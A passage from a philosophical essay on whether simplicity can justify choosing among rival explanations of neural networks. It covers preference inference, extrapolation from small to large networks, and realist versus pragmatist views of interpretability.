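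Another reply is that the argument would also discredit physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions. We could use the true laws and initial conditions to generate a list of everything that ever happens, then propose that there were no initial conditions and that the only law is that the listed events happen. This strange theory is hardly longer than the true one, yet most physicists don't think it threatens their use of simplicity. The comparison does show that an explanation can be nearly as short as the best one without being a serious rival. But getting the division wrong has worse consequences for an AI system that acts on someone's preferences. For example, it may take the umbrella away from the man carrying it if it concludes that he wants to get wet.

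Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need some normative assumptions, such as what counts as approximately rational behaviour. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share such assumptions.

Researchers can examine a neural network's internal parts as well as its behaviour. If one part represented a goal and another planned, they could change the goal and see whether the network's actions changed to match. A matching change would rule out a planner that ignores goals. However, a network may not have separate parts of this kind. If it doesn't, researchers may still find it useful to describe the network as wanting things, but they can't determine from its internal parts which description is correct.

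### From small networks to large ones

When researchers can find interventions that separate the rival explanations, they don't have to justify simplicity. They still assume that the experiment would come out the same way tomorrow, but so does everyone who uses induction. When the rivals are mirror images, like {A} and {B}, they are equally simple, so researchers couldn't use simplicity to choose between them even if it were a sign of truth. The circularity returns when researchers generalize from networks they can check to networks they can't.

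Suppose the simplest explanation has turned out to be correct in 500 small networks with known mechanisms, and someone concludes that it is probably correct in a language model with billions of weights. The same record also fits the hypothesis that simple explanations are correct in networks with up to a million weights and wrong in larger ones. If we dismiss this hypothesis because it is more complicated, our argument is rule-circular, like the track-record argument.

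The rival here, though, is less contrived than the grue hypothesis. Larger networks have more room for redundant parts, and Méloux and colleagues found far more explanations in wider networks than in narrow ones. Redundant pathways may also be active only for certain inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that finding interventions to separate such pathways in larger networks is an open problem. Like the optometrist's test results, these are positive reasons for doubt, and they don't depend on concerns about rule-circularity.

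Researchers can respond by testing networks of intermediate sizes to see where simple explanations begin to fail. This won't remove the circularity, because the largest models will probably remain beyond the range of the tests. But it would replace a general trust in simplicity with a measurable trend, and scientists routinely extend trends a little beyond their data.

How much this matters depends on what one wants from an explanation. Realists about mechanisms think a network carries out a particular algorithm and want to know which one, so they need evidence that singles it out. They can't use simplicity as a substitute, because in the two-pathway network the smaller circuits were simpler but left out half the mechanism. If two explanations agree about every possible intervention, realists can say either that both describe the same mechanism in different words or that there is a fact about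 the network that nobody can discover.

Pragmatists judge an explanation by how well it helps people predict and control the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a version of this view. On this view, researchers should first state which questions the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure mistakes. Which explanation does best is then a matter of fact. Because people can keep only a handful of interacting parts in mind, researchers may consider only simple explanations, as long as they report this restriction as an assumption. Van Fraassen could accept this use of simplicity.

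But pragmatists can't safely ignore pathways that their questions haven't yet led them to find. Suppose an engineer has used {A} to predict the two-pathway network's output, and the predictions have always been correct. She then wants to stop the network from ever outputting 1, so she switches off A. The output doesn't change, because B is still copying the input.
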